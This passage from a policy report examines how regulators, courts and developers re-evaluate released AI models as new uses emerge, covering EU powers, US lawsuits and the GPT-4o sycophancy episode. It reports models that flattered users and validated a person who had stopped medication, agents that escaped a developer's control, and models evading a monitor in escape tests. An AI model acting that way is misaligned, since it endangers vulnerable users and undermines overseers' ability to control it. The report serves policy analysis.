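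On 27 November the AI Office invited experts to a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations". The European Commission's *Call for participants* uses the term for evaluations in which independent evaluators work with a developer's staff, systems and documents over an extended period, with access similar to an employee's. The workshop will discuss which records the evaluators should see, how long they should stay and what they may publish. Access to a developer's monitoring systems could be especially useful for finding new uses, because the evaluators could see whether the company had missed or ignored any.

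None of the publicly known steps concerned a particular new use. The August question about monitoring came closest, but it was about developers' procedures. The Commission has not announced any evaluation under Article 92 or measure under Article 93. It had good reason to deal with the break-ins first, and four months is a short time. But there is no evidence yet of how well these powers would work against a harmful use that spread without an incident.

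### Outside evaluators under the EU code

The EU code gives some independent evaluators access without the Commission having to open a case. Under Measure 3.5, developers that sign the code must give an "adequate number" of them free access after release to:

- the most capable version of the model on the market, for the systemic risk in question;
- that version's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering, if available;
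- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and its chain of thought if available.

Evaluators need the version with few safeguards because a refusal can hide an ability. If the public model declines to write manipulative messages, they cannot use it to find out how persuasive the messages would be if somebody got around the refusal.

Developers choose the evaluators but must publish their selection criteria. They may use the results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and they need the evaluators' permission to train on the test questions or answers. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators over tests or published findings, for example by suing them or closing their accounts.

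This protection applies only if evaluators do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, under which the developer can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days. The delay can be longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the systemic risk.

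The access is valuable, but it covers only systemic risks, and developers can withhold it if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. Researchers studying everyday emotional support would probably have no right to it. Those who qualified would receive a model to test but no records of how the public uses it.

### Federal review in the United States

US federal review of AI models takes place mainly in the weeks before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Tests run in that period can cover only the uses that officials and developers think of at the time.

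The government has also acted after release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. This was much faster and more drastic than anything the EU has done. But export controls are meant to govern who may receive a technology, so they are a poor basis for deciding whether a chatbot gives acceptable medical or voting advice.

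Congress is considering three proposals that would put federal powers on a clearer footing. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much the regulator could do once a model was in use:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act centres on approval before release. An approval can't take account of a use that begins six months later unless the regulator can reopen it.
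- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so a regulator that found a harmful new use would have less to measure it against.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would be in the best position to notice a new use, if their work continued after release and covered records of use.

None of the three is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

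### Government testing institutes

Some governments test models through institutes that are not regulators. The UK AI Security Institute is a government research body that tests advanced models before and after release, mainly for serious dangers such as help with cyberattacks. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the institute reported that recent models told to escape from weak simulated test environments were more likely to get past a monitor that saw only their actions. The finding could affect the safety case for a released model, although it is not evidence of how the public uses that model.

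The institute has also studied the ordinary use of chatbots for political information. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,499 people in the UK for *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) and found that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 election. They then ran randomised trials with 2,858 people, in which talking to a chatbot improved political knowledge about as much as searching the internet.

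This study is a good model for re-evaluating a new use, because the researchers measured both how common the use was and how it affected people. Its result doesn't contradict the Dutch authority's finding, which was about choosing a party. But the institute can't force a company to hand over records or change its product.

An institute can test a model without any company's cooperation if the model's parameters are free to download. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST, published tests of released models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The center compared them with American models on performance and security, and measured how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. These are reasonable things to test, but a government that tests only its rivals' models this way gives the public an incomplete picture.

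### Staffing, secrecy and political misuse

The EU's evaluation unit may be too small for its job. It had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If each evaluation took six people two months, a unit of that size doing nothing else could complete 36 a year. That would cover only a few uses of each leading model, and the staff also have to read incident reports and developers' risk reports.

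Supporters can reply that the unit doesn't need to test everything. It can choose the uses that could cause the most serious harm, hire outside experts and draw on the scientific panel. The threat of an evaluation may also lead developers to do more of their own testing. But good outside evaluators are scarce, and many have worked for the developers. The implementing regulation requires the Commission to consider an expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. This check makes the results more trustworthy but leaves fewer people to choose from.

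Developers worry that evaluators could leak trade secrets or a model's parameters. The concern is serious because anyone who obtained the parameters could run the model without its safeguards. The regulation requires outside experts to keep information confidential and maintain security measures, and developers can raise concerns about an expert's independence or qualifications. Many evaluations of a new use wouldn't need the parameters. For example, the AI Office could test a model's voting advice through an ordinary connection.

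Secrecy can also keep useful findings from the public. Article 92 doesn't require the AI Office to publish an evaluation's results, and the Commission has not named the companies that received its first requests. An unpublished evaluation might lead a developer to change its model, but voters would not know to distrust the model's advice. The Dutch authority published its results, so its warning reached voters before the election.

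Political misuse is harder to guard against. A government could order repeated tests of a model that criticises it, or treat unwelcome answers as a danger to democracy. The risk is greatest for uses like voting advice, because officials would be judging how a model treats their own parties. Such misuse would be hard to detect in the US, where the administration's refusal to release information about its testing framework makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether it treats companies alike (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

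EU law gives developers some protection against unfair penalties. The Commission must give reasons when it demands access to a model, and a developer has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it. The developer can also challenge a decision in court. These rules do less to protect the public from a Commission that avoids a politically awkward case. For voting advice, an authority can at least use a standard that it didn't write, such as the two voting tools in the Dutch test.

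## The view that liability and voluntary action should do most of the work

Political misuse and overstretched evaluators would be smaller problems if the law did not require re-evaluation. On this view, companies should decide for themselves which new uses of their models to test, and courts should make them pay if they decide badly and someone gets hurt.

### The case against fixed duties

People constantly find new uses for chat assistants. Most are harmless, such as planning a week's meals or rehearsing a wedding speech, and some are valuable, such as explaining political terms to voters. Nobody could assess every new use, and if a rule required it, most of the money spent on assessment would go to harmless ones.

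A company that has to pay for harm can be more selective about which uses it tests. Suppose a developer expects that people who ask its assistant about their medication will suffer ten serious injuries a year, each costing the company €1 million. If it can prevent half of them by spending €1 million on tests and repairs, it saves €4 million overall. It would spend nothing on testing how the assistant writes wedding speeches. Officials don't have to list the uses to test, and the company can act on information that only it has.

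Fixed duties can also favour large firms. A €200,000 assessment would take a tenth of the yearly revenue of a start-up with €2 million in sales, but a negligible share of the revenue of a company the size of Google. And if people must wait for an assessment before using a model in a new way, they lose the benefits in the meantime. This objection about delay is stronger against the AI Act's rule on changes of purpose, which requires a conformity assessment, than against the EU code, which lets a developer keep its model on the market while it studies a new use.

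### Who makes this case

Most supporters defend only part of this view. In IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade body, complained that the EU code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers". It objected to the code as a whole and didn't single out the duty to reassess models.

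Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, makes a similar argument for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank. US states have introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, and Ambrose warns that the resulting patchwork of laws could complicate compliance without protecting children much. Ambrose prefers parental controls, industry standards and targeted safeguards against documented harms. Applied to new uses in general, this approach would mean waiting for evidence of harm and then targeting that harm.

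President Trump backed voluntary action on 29 September 2026 by signing an accord with leaders of companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*. An auditor could also confirm that a company's controls work as designed without checking whether they cover a new use.

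In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that if liability made companies pay for the risks they create, they would have a reason to find the best precautions themselves. But Weil is mainly concerned with catastrophes, and he wants much stronger liability than US law now provides. The economic argument for fewer mandatory tests depends on companies paying for the harm they cause, so people who oppose both mandatory tests and strong liability can't rely on it.

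### The comparison with off-label prescribing

In the United States, a doctor may prescribe an approved drug for a purpose that the FDA has not approved, known as off-label use. The drug's maker may not freely promote that use, so it has a reason to run trials if it wants to advertise it. A similar rule for AI would let people use a model for almost anything but would require a developer to have evidence before advertising a particular use.

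*Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2024 law review note, describes off-label prescribing as common and often good for patients. But in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (2016), Eguale and colleagues followed about 46,000 patients in Quebec and found 19.7 adverse drug events per 10,000 person-months of off-label use, compared with 12.5 for approved uses. The risk was about the same as for approved uses when strong scientific evidence supported the off-label use, but roughly 50% higher without such evidence, after adjustment for differences between patients.

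The study was observational, so some of the difference may come from doctors trying unproven treatments on sicker patients. Its results still support both sides. People can safely use a product for a purpose no regulator has approved, but they are safer if somebody has tested it for that purpose.

The comparison fails where no trained person stands between the product and the patient. A doctor knows the patient's history, can notice side effects at the next visit, and can lose a licence for careless prescribing. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports on a lawsuit in which parents allege that ChatGPT, with no such person involved, designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive.

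The comparison works better when a professional uses the model, such as a pharmacist who asks it to check for dangerous drug combinations. Even then, the law review note warns that health professionals may not know enough about AI to make an informed decision about off-label use of a device. A developer can also change a model overnight, while a drug's ingredients stay the same. A company that invites people to ask its assistant anything is already promoting it for uses it hasn't tested, which is what the rule on drugs tries to prevent.

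### Unintended uses under the EU's new liability rules

The EU is about to extend strict liability to software. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law. Software counts as a product whether people install it or use it online, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless.

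A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, which includes unintended uses that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour" and some misuse, such as foreseeable misuse by children. The original proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, mentioned misuse in the article itself. The final directive mentions it only in the recitals, which explain the articles, so a company might argue that misuse should carry less weight.

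Under the directive, disclaimers protect a company less than they do under the AI Act's high-risk rules, because a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. If thousands of people predictably ask an assistant about their medication, a disclaimer in the terms of service is unlikely to protect the company that sells the assistant.

The directive also covers defects that arise after release. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software within its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates, so a company that runs a chat assistant on its own servers keeps control until it shuts the service down.

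Courts must consider when a product left the manufacturer's control, which matters for new uses. Suppose a company releases an assistant in January, and by June newspapers report that people use it to adjust their insulin. The company may have had no reason to foresee this use in January, but it still controls the assistant in June, when the use is plainly foreseeable. A court could therefore expect the assistant to be safe for that use by June.

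A company can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of science while the product was in its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so if university researchers had published evidence that the assistant gave dangerous insulin advice, the company could not defend itself by saying it had never checked. Member states may remove this defence for certain products.

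None of this requires a company to re-evaluate its models, and the directive expressly imposes no duty to provide updates. It gives companies a financial reason to do both, but only for certain kinds of harm: death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data not used for work. Discrimination and purely financial losses don't count by themselves. A person who followed bad medication advice could have a claim, but a voter who got biased advice could not, and a rejected job applicant would have to rely on other laws.

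A company might also argue that a chatbot's answer is information, which the directive does not treat as a product. An injured person could reply that the defect is in the software that produced the answer. Courts will have to settle this without a separate AI liability law, because the European Commission withdrew its proposal for one in February 2025, according to Law360.

### Foreseeable misuse and warnings after sale in the United States

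US product liability is mostly state law, so the details vary. In general, makers must account for foreseeable misuse as well as intended use when they design a product and write its warnings. It is less clear when a chatbot counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed.

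Many states also recognise a duty to warn customers after a sale. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), an influential summary of product liability law, sets out four conditions under which a reasonable seller would give such a warning:

- The seller knows or should know that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- The seller can identify the people to warn, who are probably unaware of the risk.
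- The seller can reach them with a warning that they can act on.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

A chatbot company can identify and reach its users more easily than a company that makes ladders, because it can show a warning in the conversation. It is harder to decide whether the company should have known about the risk. According to the Restatement's commentary, constantly monitoring products in use is usually too great a burden to expect of sellers, although they may have to investigate if they have good reason to suspect a serious risk. Makers of prescription drugs and medical devices, by contrast, have traditionally had a continuing duty to test and monitor their products.

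The reason for excusing most sellers from monitoring how customers use their products doesn't apply well to chatbots. A ladder maker would have to visit its customers' homes to learn how they use its ladders, but a company that stores conversations can search them by computer. A court could decide that such a company can reasonably be expected to monitor use, though privacy would limit how far it should go.

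### Lawsuits over chatbot conversations

In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, and other families followed. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that the company settled five cases earlier that year, including Garcia's. After the suits began, the company added pop-ups that direct users to mental health resources and stopped users under 18 from having back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots.

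These are large changes to a released product, and no regulator had to design them. The lawsuits may not be the only cause, because some senators were also investigating the company's safety practices. Because these five cases settled, they won't produce a judgment on what the company should have tested or when.

OpenAI faces a growing number of lawsuits in California. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* describes a suit by a Canadian mother over her daughter's suicide. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports on a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents people suing the company, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

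Some of the suits concern medical advice. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports on a pastor who alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says he delayed care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs.

The cases could decide how much responsibility a developer has for uses it didn't intend. When the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in 2025, the company argued that he had misused ChatGPT and that this use was unforeseeable. That argument becomes harder to make with each year of news reports about people who turn to chatbots in a crisis. But by early December 2026 there was no sign of a verdict in any of the ChatGPT cases, so it is still unclear whether a developer has to look for dangerous new uses or only respond to those it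 learns about.

### California's suit and the federal investigation

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how closely it watched them. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it days later.

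The suit is about tests of experimental models, so a win for the state would not establish a duty to re-evaluate a released one. But a company that exaggerated how well it monitored public use of a released model might face a similar claim. The suit also suggests that the public learns little from voluntary disclosure. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly.

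California is seeking court orders, the return of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, which would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. The sum could be much larger if the court counted violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests and monitors its models would probably matter more.

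The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is also investigating. News of the investigation came one day after the White House accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). According to CBS News, the FTC has confirmed that it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On 26 October, it reportedly also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). It wants documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The investigation had produced no public finding by early December.

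The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. It could pursue a company that promised to monitor its chatbot for new dangers and didn't, but a company that promised nothing would be harder to accuse of deception. This gives companies a reason to promise less, as do California's fines for breaking a published safety framework. In a separate inquiry in September 2025, the agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children before and after release.

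### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that someone has to be hurt before anyone can sue. Garcia's lawsuit may have made Character.AI safer for other teenagers, but it came after her son's death. Supporters reply that the threat of a lawsuit makes companies act before anyone is hurt, like the developer that tests its medication advice to avoid paying for injuries. This reply is reasonable if the company can foresee the use and expects to pay.

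Often the developer won't expect to pay in full. Suppose only one in 20 of the people injured by the medication advice recovers any money, because the others don't sue, run out of time or lose. The developer's expected bill falls from €10 million a year to €500,000. Testing that costs €1 million and prevents half the injuries would now save it only €250,000, so it would lose money by testing, although the injuries are as bad as before.

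Causation is especially hard to prove when a harm has many possible causes. Suppose a chatbot raises the number of suicides among a million vulnerable users from 10 to 15. It has caused five deaths, but statistically there is only a one-in-three chance that it made the difference in any one of the 15 cases. US civil courts usually require plaintiffs to show that causation is more likely than not, so all 15 families would lose on this evidence alone. Records of the conversations may provide much more evidence in a particular case, which is one reason plaintiffs in these lawsuits rely on them.

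The EU directive offers a partial answer. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. When the science makes the cause too difficult to prove, it can be enough for the claimant to show that the defect was a likely cause, though a one-in-three chance might still not satisfy a court.

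A company may also be unable to pay damages. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 with $50 million to $100 million in assets, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million. Character.AI blamed high development costs, so lawsuits may not have caused the bankruptcy, but the case shows that a start-up with a popular chatbot can run out of money while people are still bringing claims. Compulsory insurance would help, and insurers might demand tests before covering a product. The directive lets member states set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, but a scheme that a company doesn't pay into gives it no reason to test.

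Money cannot compensate someone who has died, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe. Weil proposes making companies pay extra damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger, so that they pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Courts would have to estimate the probability of disasters that have never occurred. The proposal also depends on smaller accidents happening first.

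Some harms are spread across so many people that nobody has much to sue for. If a chatbot steers a million voters towards the same two parties, the harm is to the election, and no individual voter has lost anything a court could easily value. In its test, the Dutch authority examined a problem that a damages claim would probably never have addressed.

Where people can sue, fixed safety duties make their cases easier to win. Under the EU directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Someone injured by an assistant whose maker had skipped a compulsory assessment might be able to rely on that failure without explaining what was wrong with the model. They could not do so if the law required no assessment.

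## Can new uses be foreseen before release?

If developers can foresee most uses of a model, they can test for them before release and will seldom have to re-evaluate it because of new uses. Otherwise, even very good tests will go out of date, and someone has to keep checking the model after release. The question matters most for general assistants, which developers sell without a particular use in mind.

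An April 2025 update to ChatGPT is unusually well documented because OpenAI published an account of what it had tested and what it had missed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and flattered users too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to how the company trained the new version. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and had made changes involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

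OpenAI put the new version through its usual checks:

- automated tests of maths, coding, chat performance and personality
- safety tests, mostly concerning malicious users but also covering questions about suicide and health
- hands-on sessions with in-house experts, which staff call "vibe checks"
- an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company looked at their ratings and how they used it

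The automated test results generally looked good, and people in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. But none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work had not become part of the release process.

The model's behaviour "felt" slightly off to some of the expert testers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Four employees told the reporters that people in the A/B test were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI weighed a few testers' unease against these encouraging figures and launched the update, which it later called the wrong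 decision.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users soon complained about absurd flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a more serious case, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT reportedly began its reply with "I'm proud of you". By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

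OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when other measurements looked good. It also wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how many people now used ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had not seen "as much even a year ago". This use had not been a primary focus, but the company said it would become a more meaningful part of its safety work.

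### A changed model and a changed use

The sudden increase in flattery came from the changed model, since people were presumably asking ChatGPT much the same things on Friday as they had on Wednesday. OpenAI tested the changed model, but its tests no longer matched what people used ChatGPT for. An assistant that agrees too readily is a nuisance when it edits emails, but it can be dangerous when people ask it whether to stop taking their medication.

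Suppose a chatbot has a million personal conversations a day and wrongly encourages the user in 2% of them, or 20,000. Over the next year, personal conversations rise to five million a day, and then an update raises the error rate to 6%. The chatbot now wrongly encourages users in 300,000 conversations a day. Withdrawing the update lowers this to 100,000, which is still five times the number a year earlier, even though the error rate is back to 2%.

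Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders had already received puzzling emails in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents later sued the company, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide that same month. OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet for signs of distress.

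The version that OpenAI restored in April also had a sycophancy problem. It dated from late March, and Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because the March version was better at maths, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default until August, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which was less validating.

### Whether OpenAI could have known

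People were confiding in chatbots long before ChatGPT. In the mid-1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. Weizenbaum later recalled that after a few exchanges with the program, his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room.

Researchers expected the same of language models. Weidinger and colleagues (2021) gave an example in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. A user feels so anxious and sad that they want therapy or a friend, and the model answers that it is a fully qualified therapist. The researchers labelled this an "anticipated risk" and called for more analysis of how likely it was.

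OpenAI had already experienced the problem directly by then. In 2020, its technology powered Replika, an app for creating AI companions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that distressed users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study that also found patterns of emotional dependence in 582 posts about mental health by Replika users.

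Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the company's model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". After an internal debate, OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI prohibited developers from using its tools for adult content. The rule did not address user dependence.

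The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety report OpenAI published when it released the model, discusses emotional reliance and mentions testers who used phrases such as "This is our last day together". OpenAI described these instances as apparently benign and promised further study, but set no threshold for how much reliance would be too much. For political persuasion, by contrast, it surveyed more than 3,800 people about the effects of the model's voice on their opinions, and a "high" risk score would have delayed release until the company had reduced the risk.

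OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab jointly carried out the further study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). The researchers analysed more than three million conversations and ran a 28-day trial with 981 people. Very heavy users showed more signs of emotional dependence, though the researchers couldn't conclude that ChatGPT had caused it. They posted the paper in early April 2025, about three weeks before the update. In the introduction, they warn that a chatbot may use sycophancy to get higher ratings from users, which is close to what OpenAI later found had gone wrong.

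OpenAI could also have tested for sycophancy. Its published rules for its models already included "don't be sycophantic", and its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

### Unimagined and unprioritised uses

A use can surprise a developer because nobody there imagined it, or because somebody did but the company gave it no priority. OpenAI gave no priority to emotional support as a use. Its staff had described, debated and studied it, but no release depended on the results.

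OpenAI already knew of the problem from its research, so more imaginative testing, which can uncover uses nobody has thought of, would have added little. The company lacked a rule for when to add a known problem to its release tests. In 2024, for example, it could have decided to require a test of emotional reliance once personal conversations passed ten million a day. The EU code similarly lists conditions that would undermine a risk assessment.

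In OpenAI's defence, the right warning is easy to pick out afterwards. Weidinger and colleagues discussed many other risks, including scams, surveillance and disinformation, and no company could give all of them the same attention. They also warned that it is hard to work out all possible uses of a language model. OpenAI's statement about personal advice concerns how common that use had become, and the company may well not have expected it to grow so fast. Georgetown Law has asked what OpenAI's internal documents show about its knowledge of the risk, and the company's public account doesn't answer that question.

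There was also some warning that withdrawing a model could upset its users. In November 2024, Phang and colleagues surveyed about 4,000 ChatGPT users and found that they were sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality. Heavy users reported slightly more distress. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some people grieved. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) documents users who described losing a friend, and one who compared using a new model to "meeting a new person". Withdrawing a model is one of the main remedies after a bad re-evaluation, so developers need to assess how withdrawal will affect people who rely on the model.

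### How use has changed

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the largest published study of ChatGPT's use, partly supports OpenAI's claim about growth. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, used software to classify one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. They combined the results with exact counts of all messages on consumer accounts.

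| Type of message | Daily messages, June 2024 | Daily messages, June 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not related to work | 238 million (53%) | 1,911 million (73%) | 8 times |
| Related to work | 213 million (47%) | 716 million (27%) | 3.4 times |

Most of the shift away from work happened because existing ChatGPT users changed what they did with it, and new users account for only a little. A developer that surveyed its customers only at release would soon have had outdated information about how they used the product.

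In the sample, 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. That share of all messages in June 2025 would be about 50 million a day. The same share a year earlier would have been about nine million a day. A use can therefore grow almost sixfold while its share of messages stays the same, and a trigger based only on percentages would miss that growth.

The true number may be higher. The sample leaves out users who said they were under 18, deleted conversations, and people who opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. Some personal advice probably falls under other headings, such as health or how-to advice. The share of messages that express something without asking for information or help rose from just under 8% to 13.8% in about a year, but these include small talk as well as confessions. None of the published figures tracks "deeply personal advice", so outsiders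 can't check exactly when this use began to grow rapidly.

Later data show the same shift towards personal use. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the share of work messages on consumer ChatGPT kept falling through December 2025. Anthropic's March 2026 Economic Index report found that personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of use on Claude.ai, the company's consumer service, between November 2025 and February 2026. Part of that rise may be seasonal, since coursework use fell during some countries' winter holidays.

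The March report also contains some of the best evidence that new uses are rare. Although use had become more varied, almost all the tasks in the February sample had appeared in at least one of Anthropic's earlier samples. But Anthropic sorts tasks using O*NET, a US government database of what people do in their jobs, which is poorly suited to finding new personal uses, such as asking a chatbot whether to leave a husband. Broad categories can also hide important differences. In 2022, a tester could easily have foreseen that people would ask chatbots for advice and still not have thought to compare a chatbot's voting advice across parties.

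Some changes in use follow the calendar, so developers can plan for them. Anthropic's June 2026 report found that personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people asked for more emotional support and medical advice. In the US, tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Election dates are also known in advance, so the Dutch authority could test voting advice without waiting for a scandal.

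New features also make some uses predictable. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that messages about images and other media rose to 7.8% of the total after the company released a new image generator in April 2026. It was easy to predict that people would use the generator, but it would have been harder to predict which images would cause trouble.

### Abilities that people discover after release

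A developer may also miss a use because it doesn't know what its model can do. In 2022, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, by Kojima and colleagues, reported that a version of GPT-3 that was already available did much better at arithmetic, without retraining, when the words "Let's think step by step" were added to the questions. Its score rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of school maths problems. A tester who had asked the questions without those words would have concluded that the model was bad at arithmetic.

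Developers have since trained models to reason before answering, so the phrase now matters much less. But people still discover what models can do by trying things. In April 2025, days after OpenAI released its o3 model, TechCrunch reported that users were giving it photos of menus, streets and buildings and asking where the photos were taken. The model was often good at this, which could help stalkers as well as tourists. TechCrunch noted that OpenAI's safety report on the model didn't address the issue. OpenAI replied that finding locations could be useful in emergencies, and that it had trained its models to refuse requests for private information.

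People had been locating photos for fun for years in the online game GeoGuessr, so a developer could have imagined chatbots being used for it, but users discovered how well an ordinary chatbot could do it for anyone who asked. A developer could have found that out before release by testing the model on a few hundred photos, if it had thought the test worth running.

The evidence that people gradually learn to get more out of a model is less direct. Anthropic found in March 2026 that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about four percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation, after adjusting for the task, model and country. Anthropic used Claude to classify conversations as successful, and people who signed up early may have been more skilled to begin with. But if experience explains even part of the gap, testers who have only a few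 weeks with a new model will underestimate what its users will eventually do.

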